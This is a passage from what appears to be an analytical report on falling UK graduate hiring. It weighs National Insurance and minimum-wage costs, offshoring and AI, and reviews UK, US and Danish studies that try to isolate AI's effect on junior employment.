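| £9,100 | £0 | £615 | 6.8% |
| £24,785 (full-time minimum wage) | £2,164 | £2,968 | 3.2% |
| £32,000 | £3,160 | £4,050 | 2.8% |
| £70,000 | £8,404 | £9,750 | 1.9% |

For an intake of 40 graduates on £32,000, the increase comes to about £36,000 a year, roughly the cost of employing one of them. A company with a fixed budget for graduate pay would have to hire 39 instead of 40.

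The tax on everyone else matters much more. A company with 10,000 employees earning £40,000 on average would pay nearly £9.9 million a year in extra tax. If it took on 200 graduates a year at £32,000 each, they would cost £7.2 million in pay and National Insurance, so cancelling the entire intake would not recover the extra tax. Few companies would go that far, but a CFO looking for part of the £9.9 million might well start by cutting posts that are still empty. That CFO could truthfully tell Deloitte that company-wide cost control had reduced graduate hiring.

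Small firms are partly protected because eligible employers can take up to £10,500 a year off their National Insurance bill. That more than covers the employer contributions for two graduates earning £32,000 each. The allowance makes almost no difference to a company with thousands of staff.

### How employers responded to higher employment costs

The best evidence on the tax comes from other CFOs. Soon after the government announced the change, the Bank of England asked firms in its Decision Maker Panel how they expected to respond, and it later asked how they had responded. Firms could choose more than one answer. The Bank's *Latest results from the Decision Maker Panel survey* (2025) reports both sets of answers.

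| Response to the tax rise | Expected, November 2024 to January 2025 | Reported, August to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower profit margins | 62% | 64% |
| Fewer employees | 53% | 44% |
| Higher prices | 56% | 37% |
| Lower wages | 38% | 17% |

More than two in five firms said the tax had left them with fewer employees than they would otherwise have had. Some may have cut jobs, and others may only have grown more slowly. CFOs overestimated most of the tax's effects, including the effect on staff.

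Firms that reported fewer employees because of the tax shrank by 4.5% in the year to November 2025, while the others grew by 2.1%. The gap was 6.6 percentage points, but it had already been 2.9 points in November 2024, months before the tax went up. Some firms may have cut jobs early because they knew the tax would rise. Others were probably struggling anyway and blamed the tax. The Bank of England concluded that the tax was an important reason for slower job growth, though perhaps not the only one.

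The tax rise can't explain why young people's job prospects began to worsen when they did. The IFS found that employment among people aged 21 to 24 had fallen gradually since the end of 2022, almost two years before the government announced the rise. The trend did not visibly change after the announcement or in April 2025. Most people of that age are not on graduate schemes, so the total might not show a fall in graduate intakes.

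The tax also makes graduates more expensive compared with younger recruits. Employers pay no National Insurance on the first £50,270 of earnings for employees under 21 and apprentices under 25. The Low Pay Commission, which advises the government on the minimum wage, noted in its *LPC 2025 Uprating Report* (2025) that this would make younger workers relatively cheaper when the tax rose. School leavers at ISE's members start on at least £7,000 less than the £33,000 graduate median. Replacing a graduate on £33,000 with an apprentice under 25 on £26,000 therefore saves £11,200 a year, including £4,200 in National Insurance.

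Large employers that recruit both graduates and apprentices hired 1.8 graduates for every apprentice in 2025, down from 2.3 the year before, according to Times Higher Education's *Large employers hire more apprentices as graduate jobs cut back*. But apprentice recruitment at these employers had risen every year since 2015, so the tax change can at most have sped up the shift towards apprentices.

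Minimum-wage rises have less direct effect on the big graduate schemes. The rate for adults aged 21 and over is £12.71 an hour, or £24,784.50 a year for a 37.5-hour week (Prospects Luminate, 2026). The £32,000 graduate salary is 29% higher. Graduate jobs advertised on Adzuna paid much closer to the minimum, averaging £25,815 in July. The minimum will rise to £13.21 on 1 April 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026). For the same hours, that is about £25,760 a year, almost the same as the July average for those adverts.

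Long hours narrow the gap further, because the minimum is an hourly rate. Legal Cheek's *Minimum wage hike could put students off becoming lawyers* reported that some small law firms were offering starting salaries similar to those at McDonald's. Even at larger employers, a higher minimum may push up graduate pay, since graduates expect to earn noticeably more than they could without a degree. *Is the minimum wage to blame for falling youth employment?* (Cominetti, 2026) reports that the adult minimum rose by 34% between April 2022 and April 2026, while average earnings rose by 24%. A company that raises starting salaries to stay ahead of the minimum, without a bigger budget, has to hire fewer people.

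In the Bank of England's panel, 29% of firms said they had reduced employment in response to the April 2025 minimum-wage rise. The REC, a trade body for recruitment companies, found that 38% of employers had cut recruitment or headcount after such rises. Its figure may be higher because it includes unfilled vacancies, and the REC presented it while arguing against an excessive increase. Studies of employment give a less clear picture than employers' own reports. Cominetti, an economist at the Resolution Foundation, told the Low Pay Commission that the minimum wage could not confidently be blamed for falling youth employment, partly because companies in better-paid industries were also cutting jobs. In its *LPC advice to Government on 2026 minimum wage rates*, the commission had trouble separating the effect of the minimum wage from that of the National Insurance change, which firms had not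 expected and which raised their costs at the same time.

These costs are unlikely to fall soon. The government had already frozen the £5,000 threshold until April 2031, according to the law firm Freshfields. The CBI's *Autumn Budget analysis 2026* (2026) explains that, before the October 2026 Budget, employers asked for a higher threshold to support entry-level jobs. In a statement in *Responding to Autumn Budget 2026* (Vigar, 2026), Stephen Evans, chief executive of the Learning and Work Institute, a research charity, called the Budget "relatively quiet" on policy and said the government's official forecaster expected pressure on employers to reduce employment.

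### Moving junior work to other companies and countries

A company can also cut its graduate intake by sending junior work elsewhere. This work is often easy to move because a manager can write instructions for it and check the result. Typical examples are matching invoices to payments, sorting legal documents and updating spreadsheets. Meeting clients and working out what they want are harder to move.

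Companies rarely move a whole graduate job abroad. Suppose an accounting firm has 100 trainees in Britain who spend 40% of their time on routine checks, and it moves those checks to its own office in India. This removes work equal to 40 full-time jobs. If the firm needs five people in Britain to manage and review the work, it could take on 35 fewer trainees, unless it uses the spare time to serve more clients. At £36,050 each for pay and National Insurance, 35 trainees cost about £1.26 million a year. If the 40 people in India cost £15,000 each, or £600,000 in all, the firm saves around £660,000 a year. It would not normally owe UK National Insurance for them, so the 2025 rise in that tax made moving work abroad slightly more attractive.

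In Deloitte's survey, 37% of CFOs expected outsourcing or offshoring to reduce their graduate hiring, which suggests that a good number of large UK companies were considering it. But Deloitte combined outsourcing and offshoring, which affect British graduates differently. A bank that outsources its payroll to a company in Leeds may cut its own intake while the Leeds company hires more graduates. If the bank moves the payroll team to Bangalore, those jobs leave the country. The net 33% is therefore a poor guide to how many graduate jobs Britain would lose.

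About two CFOs instead expected graduate hiring to increase, which cost savings may help explain. Some of Deloitte's respondents run the UK subsidiaries of foreign groups, and British graduates can be cheaper for an American parent company to hire. Outsourcing can also save a company enough money to expand and hire graduates for other work.

AI could reverse some offshoring or make it unnecessary, because it is often good at the kind of written, checkable work that firms send overseas. If a firm moved its invoice checks to India in 2020 and automates them in 2027, the lost jobs will be in India. If it still does the checks in Britain, it can automate them or move them overseas, and either choice would put the same graduate places at risk.

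### Three ways AI could reduce graduate hiring

Deloitte asked about the "use of AI" as a single factor, but AI can reduce a graduate intake in at least three ways. It may do tasks that graduates used to do. A company may spend money on it that would otherwise have paid graduates. A company may also delay hiring until it knows what AI will be able to do. Only a company that moves money from graduate pay to AI is literally choosing AI over graduates.

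One way to tell these apart is to imagine that AI cost nothing. A company whose AI did the graduates' tasks would still hire fewer of them, while a company that had cut its intake to pay for AI could restore the places. A company that was waiting to see how AI developed would probably keep waiting, because price was not its reason for delaying.

When AI takes on junior tasks, the effect on graduate hiring depends on how much of trainees' time it saves. If 40 trainees spend 30% of their time on tasks that AI can do in half the time, the saving is 15%, or the equivalent of six trainees. The company can then hire 34 people, provided it can rearrange the remaining work and the workload doesn't grow. If lower prices bring in new clients, it may still need all 40.

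Some evidence suggests that this was happening in 2026. Large professional services firms reported less routine entry-level work, and half of the CFOs in Deloitte's UK survey expected productivity gains within a year. However, Deloitte (2026) found that only about a third of the Australian CFOs it surveyed thought AI was delivering at least the value they had expected. Employment records from companies that adopt AI are a better test than either survey.

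**AI spending and the graduate budget.** Subscriptions to AI tools are often a running cost, so they can compete with wages for the same yearly budget. At £30 a month per employee, AI software for 10,000 staff costs £3.6 million a year, about as much as employing 100 graduates. Spending can also go over budget. Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) found that most organisations would need at least several business days to pause their use of AI if it exceeded the approved limit. A CFO who discovers an overrun halfway through the year has to cover it from elsewhere, and next year's intake is one of the few large costs the company has not yet committed to.

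There is little evidence that companies pay for AI by cutting graduate hiring. Deloitte surveyed 200 CFOs in North America in early March 2026. Constellation Research's *CFOs facing the big squeeze* (2026) reports that 49% said they were under pressure to invest in new technology to save costs, and 52% were redirecting operating expenses to meet their cost targets. These figures suggest that technology budgets and savings plans were closely linked. But the redirected money could have come from travel, consultants or office space, and the published answers do not mention graduates.

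**Waiting to see what AI can do.** Graduates recruited in the autumn of 2026 may not start work until September 2027 or finish training until 2030, so a company has to guess what AI will be able to do by then. If it guesses wrong, it may have trained people for work that no longer exists. The case for delaying hiring is the same as in an uncertain economy, except that AI may keep improving, so the company could face the same decision every year.

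There is only indirect evidence that companies are delaying graduate hiring until AI's effects are clearer. In October, two-thirds of Deloitte's CFOs said they had achieved only a quarter of the changes they expected from AI, so most still expected further changes. But ISE's members cut internships and placements in 2026. A company unsure how many graduates it would need might have kept its interns, since a summer placement is a cheap way to keep the option of hiring someone later. The cuts look more like a response to tight budgets or less work, although a company planning a smaller intake would also want fewer interns.

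The net 47% of CFOs who expected AI to reduce graduate hiring could include all three groups, but probably not equally. "Use of AI" most naturally means software doing the work. A CFO who was holding back graduate places to pay for software might have cited cost control instead, and one who was waiting for better AI might not have counted waiting as use. Deloitte could learn a lot by asking CFOs whether their companies would hire more graduates if their AI tools were free.

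### Reasons to keep hiring graduates

AI could also make graduates a better investment. In the earlier example, a trainee costing £46,000 a year did work worth £30,000 in the first year and £45,000 in the second. If AI raised those values to £45,000 and £60,000, the company would get its money back in the second year instead of the fourth, and would lose less when trainees left early. In experiments, AI has helped novices with some kinds of work, though trainees who do better work with AI may not have learned to do it alone.

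Some companies may need more people to introduce AI. Deloitte's *Finance Trends 2027* describes finance leaders who are expanding their teams to help guide the change. However, those teams may be recruiting experienced specialists, which would do little for new graduates.

Cutting intakes also leaves a company with fewer experienced staff later. Suppose a company hires 40 graduates a year, and 24 of them are still there after five years and ready to run projects. If it hires only 20 in 2027 and again in 2028, about 12 will reach that stage in 2032 and another 12 in 2033, instead of 24 each year. Hiring more graduates in 2032 won't fix the shortage that year, because they will need another five years.

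A company that cuts its graduate intake could recruit experienced people from competitors instead, which can be cheaper than training its own. But if most companies cut their intakes at the same time, they will compete for the same few experienced people, and salaries will rise. Companies also have less reason to train graduates if competitors may poach them. The result can be a shortage of experienced staff, even if each company's decision is sensible on its own.

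The shortage of experienced accountants would matter less if AI could do much of their work by 2032. But if AI could do only the routine checks, companies that cut their graduate intake would have cut the training that teaches people to spot its mistakes. A CFO cannot know which will happen, and that uncertainty is also a reason to keep at least part of an intake.

### AI as an excuse for cost cuts

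Critics sometimes accuse employers of blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Employers have a motive to do so, because "we are adopting AI" sounds better to investors than "we are short of money" and makes a smaller graduate scheme look planned.

The timing gives the accusation some support. Youth employment began to fall in 2022, when, as Cominetti points out, few people were using AI tools such as ChatGPT. The IFS compared graduates with non-graduates who had left education within the previous two years and found that the relationship between their NEET rates had not changed since 2022, as one might expect if ordinary cost pressure had held back hiring of all kinds. But AI could have hurt both groups, or higher minimum wages could have reduced jobs for non-graduates while AI reduced them for graduates. NEET rates also miss graduates who settle for worse jobs. These findings make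 AI an unlikely explanation for the start of the decline, but they don't show whether a company that blamed AI in 2026 was being honest.

The July survey does not fit well with the accusation that companies blame AI for cuts they make for other reasons. CFOs could easily have blamed AI, but more of them blamed cost control. The survey did not publish individual answers, so they had less reason to impress investors than they would in a company announcement. The two answers may overlap, but the ranking does not support a headline that says CFOs put AI first.

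Conversely, a company that has replaced trainees with software may call it cost control to avoid bad publicity or a dispute with its staff. Its CFO might also sincerely believe that AI will do the work and cut the intake before anyone has checked. Evidence from the departments that lose graduates can show whether AI has replaced them. If AI has taken over their work, those departments should be using it heavily and completing as much work as before with fewer junior staff. If AI was only an excuse, they are more likely to have barely used it, and to have less work to do or a growing backlog.

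## Studies that try to isolate AI's effect on junior jobs

Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, junior employment has done worse in jobs that AI could affect heavily than in other jobs. Researchers have found this gap in the UK, the US and Denmark, and the main UK and US estimates of its size range from about 6% to 19%. They disagree about how much of the gap AI caused, because higher interest rates and remote working affected many of the same jobs at about the same time.

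### How the comparison works

Most of these studies start by giving each occupation an exposure score. Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, explained the method in an interview, *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026). Researchers list an occupation's tasks and judge which ones AI could do in half the time people now take. The share of such tasks is the occupation's score, and a company's score is the average across its employees.

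The researchers then compare what happened to exposed and less exposed jobs after ChatGPT's release:

estimated effect of AI = change in exposed jobs − change in less exposed jobs

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general fall in demand. It gives the right answer only if nothing else affected the exposed jobs more than the less exposed ones at the same time.

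Suppose a country has 1,000 junior financial analysts, whose work is exposed to AI, and 1,000 trainee electricians, whose work is not. Three years later it has 880 analysts and 980 electricians, falls of 12% and 2%, so the method puts AI's effect at 10 percentage points. But suppose a weak economy eliminated 20 jobs in each occupation, higher interest rates eliminated another 50 analyst jobs by preventing many company takeovers, and banks moved 30 more to India. AI then accounts for only the remaining 20 lost analyst jobs, or two percentage points, so the estimate is five times too high.

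The comparison can also underestimate AI's effect. If higher interest rates had stopped construction projects and eliminated another 100 electricians' jobs, employment in both groups would have fallen by 12% and the estimated effect of AI would be zero.

Researchers usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends before ChatGPT. They can also compare only occupations that are about equally sensitive to interest rates or equally suited to remote work. These checks help, but two groups can follow similar trends for years and then diverge for a reason nobody measured.

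The estimates are also relative, so they can be larger than the actual fall in jobs. Suppose 100 young people have exposed jobs and 100 have less exposed ones. AI removes eight of the exposed jobs, and the eight people who would have had them find less exposed work instead, leaving 92 people in exposed jobs and 108 in less exposed ones. Exposed employment has fallen by 8%, but it is 15% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed employment, even though nobody is out of work.

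### Studies of UK companies and job adverts

Klein Teeselink applied this method to millions of UK job adverts and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. According to Vickers in PoliticsHome, highly exposed companies cut total employment by 4.5% and junior positions by 5.8%. Egan (2026) adds in *Generative AI* that these companies were 16 percentage points less likely to post new vacancies. Klein Teeselink told Singh that the decline was mostly in high-wage industries, while in low-wage industries exposed and less exposed companies behaved much the same. Many large graduate recruiters are in high-wage industries, so the study is more relevant to graduate schemes than its averages suggest.

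Klein Teeselink said that companies more and less exposed to AI had followed very similar trends before ChatGPT. But the data begin in 2021, so that check covers less than two years, and those years included the hiring boom after the pandemic. Companies that had hired too many office staff during the boom might have cut back in 2023 even without AI.

Even if AI was the cause, companies may not have been using it to do junior work. Klein Teeselink told Singh that the result "could all just reflect uncertainty", with employers hiring less because they do not know whether they will need the staff in a few years. A later study by Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey offers some support for this. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports that adverts for highly exposed occupations fell by an average of 6.1% across 39 countries. The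 falls were larger where employment protection was stricter, as one would expect if employers were worried about hiring people they might not need later.

Klein Teeselink and Carey also looked at which parts of a job AI could do. If AI takes over the difficult parts, more people can do the job and its pay tends to fall. Taking over the easy parts makes the job harder, so fewer people are qualified for it, which could be bad for graduates because they usually begin with those parts.

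In *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), Henseke, Davies and colleagues built an index of British jobs' exposure to AI. They found that by the second quarter of 2025, vacancies were about 5.5% lower than if the earlier relationship between exposure and hiring had continued. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) cautioned that the study did not control for changes to National Insurance. But the April 2025 tax rise was proportionately larger for low-paid jobs, and exposed workers tend to be better paid, at least in the US, according to Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). The tax should therefore have directly narrowed the hiring gap between more and less exposed jobs. It could still have widened the gap if large companies paid for it by cutting graduate office jobs.

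Two Bank of England employees have analysed job adverts for its staff blog, which carries their own views, not the Bank's. Egan found that new adverts in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by almost 40% since mid-2022, more than twice the fall in the least exposed fifth. This is a weaker test than Klein Teeselink's because it starts at the peak of the hiring boom, several months before ChatGPT was released. Egan also warned that exposed occupations may simply suffer more when the economy slows.

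The other analysis, Schlicht's *Canaries in the column?* (2026), covers the period up to early 2026. Adverts fell by 15% in the most exposed third of occupations, 10% in the middle third and 6% in the least exposed third. They fell by 23% in customer service and 22% in administration. These percentages seem to be average yearly changes, which would explain why they are so much smaller than Egan's. Schlicht found a strong correlation between exposure and falling adverts across 26 groups of occupations but almost none across industries, and attributed the difference to industries mixing exposed and less exposed jobs. Schlicht considered it too early to say with confidence whether the pandemic hiring boom, remote work, labour costs or AI was responsible, because they all overlapped.

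Neither analysis separates junior jobs from senior ones. Fewer job adverts also do not necessarily mean fewer people in work. *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?*, by the think tank British Progress, used official survey data up to March 2026 and found that AI-exposed occupations had added a small number of jobs. Employment could grow while recruitment fell if existing staff stayed in their jobs longer. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* called for more work on how well exposure scores predict what happens to jobs.

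### US payroll records

The best-known American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records, which show who was actually employed. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at companies that use the payroll firm ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had grown as fast as the rest. About half of that gap is a fall in employment, and the other half is growth that did not happen.

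Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, so a general decline in those occupations is a less likely explanation. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. The shortfall for young workers was 15% in July 2025 and widened by four percentage points in less than a year.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues separately compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, and estimated a gap of 18 percentage points for young workers. The standard error is 3.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 25 points. The estimate is fairly precise, but the interval covers only statistical noise, not the chance that something other than AI caused the gap.

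Higher interest rates are an obvious possible cause of the fall in junior hiring, because rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Iscenko and Curto Millet found in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) that adverts for junior and senior roles in occupations highly exposed to AI had declined roughly in parallel since the spring of 2022. If AI were mainly replacing juniors, junior adverts would probably have fallen faster. But one advert can cover many graduate places, so payrolls are a better measure of how many juniors companies employ.

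Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded by accounting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and the gap hardly changed. Their measure may miss part of the effect, since it relies on data from before 2020 and mostly captures industries that make goods. A stronger reply is that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

Education is a more serious problem. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to 9 points, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to 20 points. Something else, such as lost learning during the pandemic, could have been hurting young graduates. AI could also be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

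The most relevant comparison for graduate hiring is between graduate jobs. In occupations where more than 70% of workers had degrees, employment fell overall, but the fall differed much less between jobs more and less exposed to AI. This is a weak test, because hardly any graduate occupations have low exposure. Still, the study is better evidence that young people in exposed jobs did badly than that AI exposure explains which graduate jobs did worst.

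The pandemic also makes the trend harder to interpret. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the earlier rise, but the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level, which a return to normal would not explain.

ADP's clients don't represent American employers as a whole, and the gap is much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points at the ADP companies and 2 points in the survey, where it may have been zero. In professional, information and financial services, however, the gaps were similar, at 23 and 21 points. These sectors are the closest to the big British graduate schemes, so the smaller national gap is little reassurance for graduates applying to banks.

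Comparing jobs within the same company gives less certain results. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement* that these estimates still point to a decline but have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation. This uncertainty matters because a comparison across companies could reflect trouble at particular employers rather than the effect of AI.

The best evidence that AI played some part comes from differences in how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work alongside it. Youth employment fell in occupations where handing tasks over was common, and the link was weaker for older workers. They found no such link for working alongside AI. Interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

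Other researchers have found similar results in different US data. Silicon Canals reported that a Census Bureau study of government records found early-career employment in the groups most exposed to AI was 12% lower after ten quarters. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), from the Dallas Fed, found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be specific to ADP's clients, but all of these studies use exposure scores, so they could be wrong about its cause in the same way.

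### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that studies based on AI exposure scores have been measuring the effects of working from home. Remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so companies may prefer people who already know the job. It also spread mainly through the office jobs that AI can affect. When Lambert and Schindler ranked US occupations by exposure to AI and by exposure to remote work, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77.

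Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job adverts from the US, UK, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, AI exposure and remote-work exposure each predicted a similar fall in the share of new hires who were junior. The difference between jobs with fairly low and fairly high exposure was around five percentage points by 2025. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, while AI's shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero.

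To separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, researchers rely on jobs that are highly exposed to only one of them. Bank tellers and receptionists have high AI exposure but cannot easily work from home, while many lawyers and therapists can work from home but have lower AI exposure. If junior jobs decline among tellers but not therapists, AI is the more likely cause. Relatively few jobs fit either pattern, so the result can depend on which data researchers use.

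Brynjolfsson and colleagues got a different result when they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with the ADP records. AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires after they accounted for remote work. They also found that, among jobs that cannot be done from home, young workers exposed to AI did worse. One possible reason for the difference is that Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and classified people as junior by their role and work history, whereas ADP's records give workers' ages.

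Lambert and Schindler also found, without relying on exposure scores, that employers that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 hired relatively fewer juniors from 2023 to 2025 than similar employers that had not. Remote work therefore probably explains some of the decline. Lambert and Schindler think some studies, including Klein Teeselink's UK study, may have attributed the effects of remote work to AI. Because of this, and because their own data include the UK, the British estimates may combine the effects of AI and remote work.

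### Companies that adopt AI

Exposure scores measure what AI could do in a job, whether or not the employer uses it. Two studies avoid this problem by comparing companies that have adopted AI with companies that have not, and they reach opposite conclusions.

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Hosseini and Lichtinger studied more than 280,000 US companies and about 65 million workers. In a version updated in May 2026, they counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Adopters made up 3.7% of the companies but employed 16% of the workers. Their junior employment began to fall relative to other companies in early 2023 and was about 9% lower after six quarters, while senior employment kept growing.

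AI adopters are larger than other companies and may also have been affected by other problems, such as the slump in technology hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore also compared juniors with seniors at the same company in the same quarter, which removes the effect of any shock that hit both groups equally. The result was again about 9%. They found no sign that juniors at these companies were unusually sensitive to interest rates.

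This test might not rule out cost control as an explanation, because cost control does not affect juniors and seniors equally. A hiring freeze mostly keeps out juniors, since seniors already have their jobs. If companies under pressure to save money were also more likely to adopt AI, junior employment would fall at companies that adopted AI even if the technology had no effect on it.

Hosseini and Lichtinger have some evidence that a hiring freeze to cut costs does not fully explain the fall in junior employment at firms that adopted AI. Junior employment at these firms fell about 7% further in occupations highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones, while a simple freeze might be expected to affect both similarly. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in the firms' adverts for junior jobs, but not in those for senior jobs. Cost pressure may well have added to the decline, but it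 does not as easily explain why those tasks in particular became less common.

However, junior employment started falling within months of ChatGPT's release, before most companies could have reorganised much work around it. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. They add that the decline may be temporary if those employers expected too much of AI.

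In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers and office clerks. Two years after ChatGPT's release, AI's average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%.

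Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations that other researchers had found in the US. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had not cut junior employment or hiring any more than other workplaces. If using AI were replacing juniors, the decline should have been steeper at the workplaces that encouraged it.

One objection is that the other workplaces were using AI too. About 40% of workers had used a chatbot for work even where the employer offered no encouragement, tools or training, so the comparison was between heavier and lighter use. Humlum and Vestergaard can answer that the result was the same at workplaces that provided their own chatbots and training, where 93% of workers had used one. But only 28% of workers there used a chatbot every day, probably too few to close many junior posts.

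The records also end in December 2024, before AI could complete long pieces of work with little supervision. The Danish study is good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 did not replace many juniors at the workplaces that used them, but it has little bearing on what British companies were doing in July 2026.

The Danish study and Hosseini and Lichtinger may disagree partly because they define adoption differently. The Danish study counts a workplace as an adopter if it encourages staff to use chatbots, whereas Hosseini and Lichtinger count American companies that set out to hire AI specialists. Neither study would necessarily detect employers that cut hiring because they expected AI to improve. If adopters and non-adopters both did this, junior jobs would decline at both, as they did in Denmark.

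### Fewer hires or more dismissals

The number of junior employees can fall because companies hire fewer or because more leave. In the American studies, the fall came mainly from reduced hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in jobs exposed to AI were leaving less often than before, and Hosseini and Lichtinger found the same for juniors at companies that adopted AI. The Census Bureau study also attributed most of the decline to fewer hires. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a Californian study with tentative evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

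A modest fall in the number of junior staff can mean a much larger fall in hiring. Suppose a company has 100 juniors, and each year 40 leave or are promoted and 40 new ones start. If one year it hires only 31 and dismisses nobody, it ends the year with 91 juniors. Junior employment has fallen by 9%, but hiring has fallen by 22.5%.

### Whether AI helps beginners most

AI usually helps beginners more than experts in a given task. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite five studies that found larger gains for less experienced or less skilled workers. In one, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave professionals writing tasks and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. Random assignment solves the main problem with the employment studies, because the two halves should differ only in their access to AI. In another, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied customer-support staff whose AI assistant suggested replies.

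These experiments measure how much each person produces, but the number of people a company hires also depends on how much work it has. So companies may not want more beginners even if AI makes each one more productive. Suppose a law firm has 100 trainees who each check 80 contracts a year, or 8,000 in all. With AI, each trainee can check 100, and competition forces the firm to cut its price by a fifth.

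| Contracts that clients want checked | Trainees needed |
|---|---|
| 8,000 (no change) | 80 |
| 10,000 (25% more) | 100 |
| 12,000 (50% more) | 120 |

The trainees are equally productive in all three rows, but the rows differ in how strongly clients respond to the lower price. Economists call this response the elasticity of demand. Klein Teeselink told Singh that economists know little about which jobs have high elasticity. Cheaper cars once created more jobs in car factories because many more people could afford them, but companies may not want many more audits just because audits cost less.

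AI may also check the contracts without a trainee. Hosseini and Lichtinger point out that AI can take away some junior tasks completely while making juniors better at the rest. Juniors could make up for the lost tasks by taking on work that seniors used to do, but Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign of this in the job adverts.

Saved time does not automatically lead to fewer staff. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. A company could use that time to clear a backlog before considering cuts to its next intake.

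### Cost control and AI in the CFOs' ranking

None of these studies tests whether cost control reduced graduate hiring more than AI did, because the usual method subtracts whatever affects all jobs equally. Suppose a company has 50 graduate places in departments exposed to AI and 50 in others. Cost control removes ten places from each group, and AI removes another three from the exposed departments. Places fall by 26% in the exposed departments and 20% in the others, so a researcher would correctly put AI's effect at six percentage points. The CFO would also be right to rank cost control first, since it removed 20 places and AI removed three.

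The gap of about 6% that Klein Teeselink found for junior positions is therefore compatible with the CFOs' ranking. But if the company had cut all 20 places from the exposed departments, the same method would have counted all 23 as AI's effect. Companies often cut office jobs to meet savings targets, so some of the effect these studies attribute to AI may come from what CFOs call cost control.

Schlicht's figures allow a rough comparison between AI and other causes in the UK. Adverts fell by 6% even in the occupations least exposed to AI, so something else was probably holding back recruitment widely. This fits with more CFOs naming cost control than AI. In the most exposed occupations, adverts fell by a further nine percentage points. If AI caused most of that extra fall, it could have removed more places in those occupations than cost control did, even though fewer CFOs named it.

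The CFOs' answers about AI may also leave out some of its effect. Klein Teeselink suggests, as do Hosseini and Lichtinger, that employers may be cutting junior hiring because of what they expect AI to do. A CFO might not have counted this as using AI.
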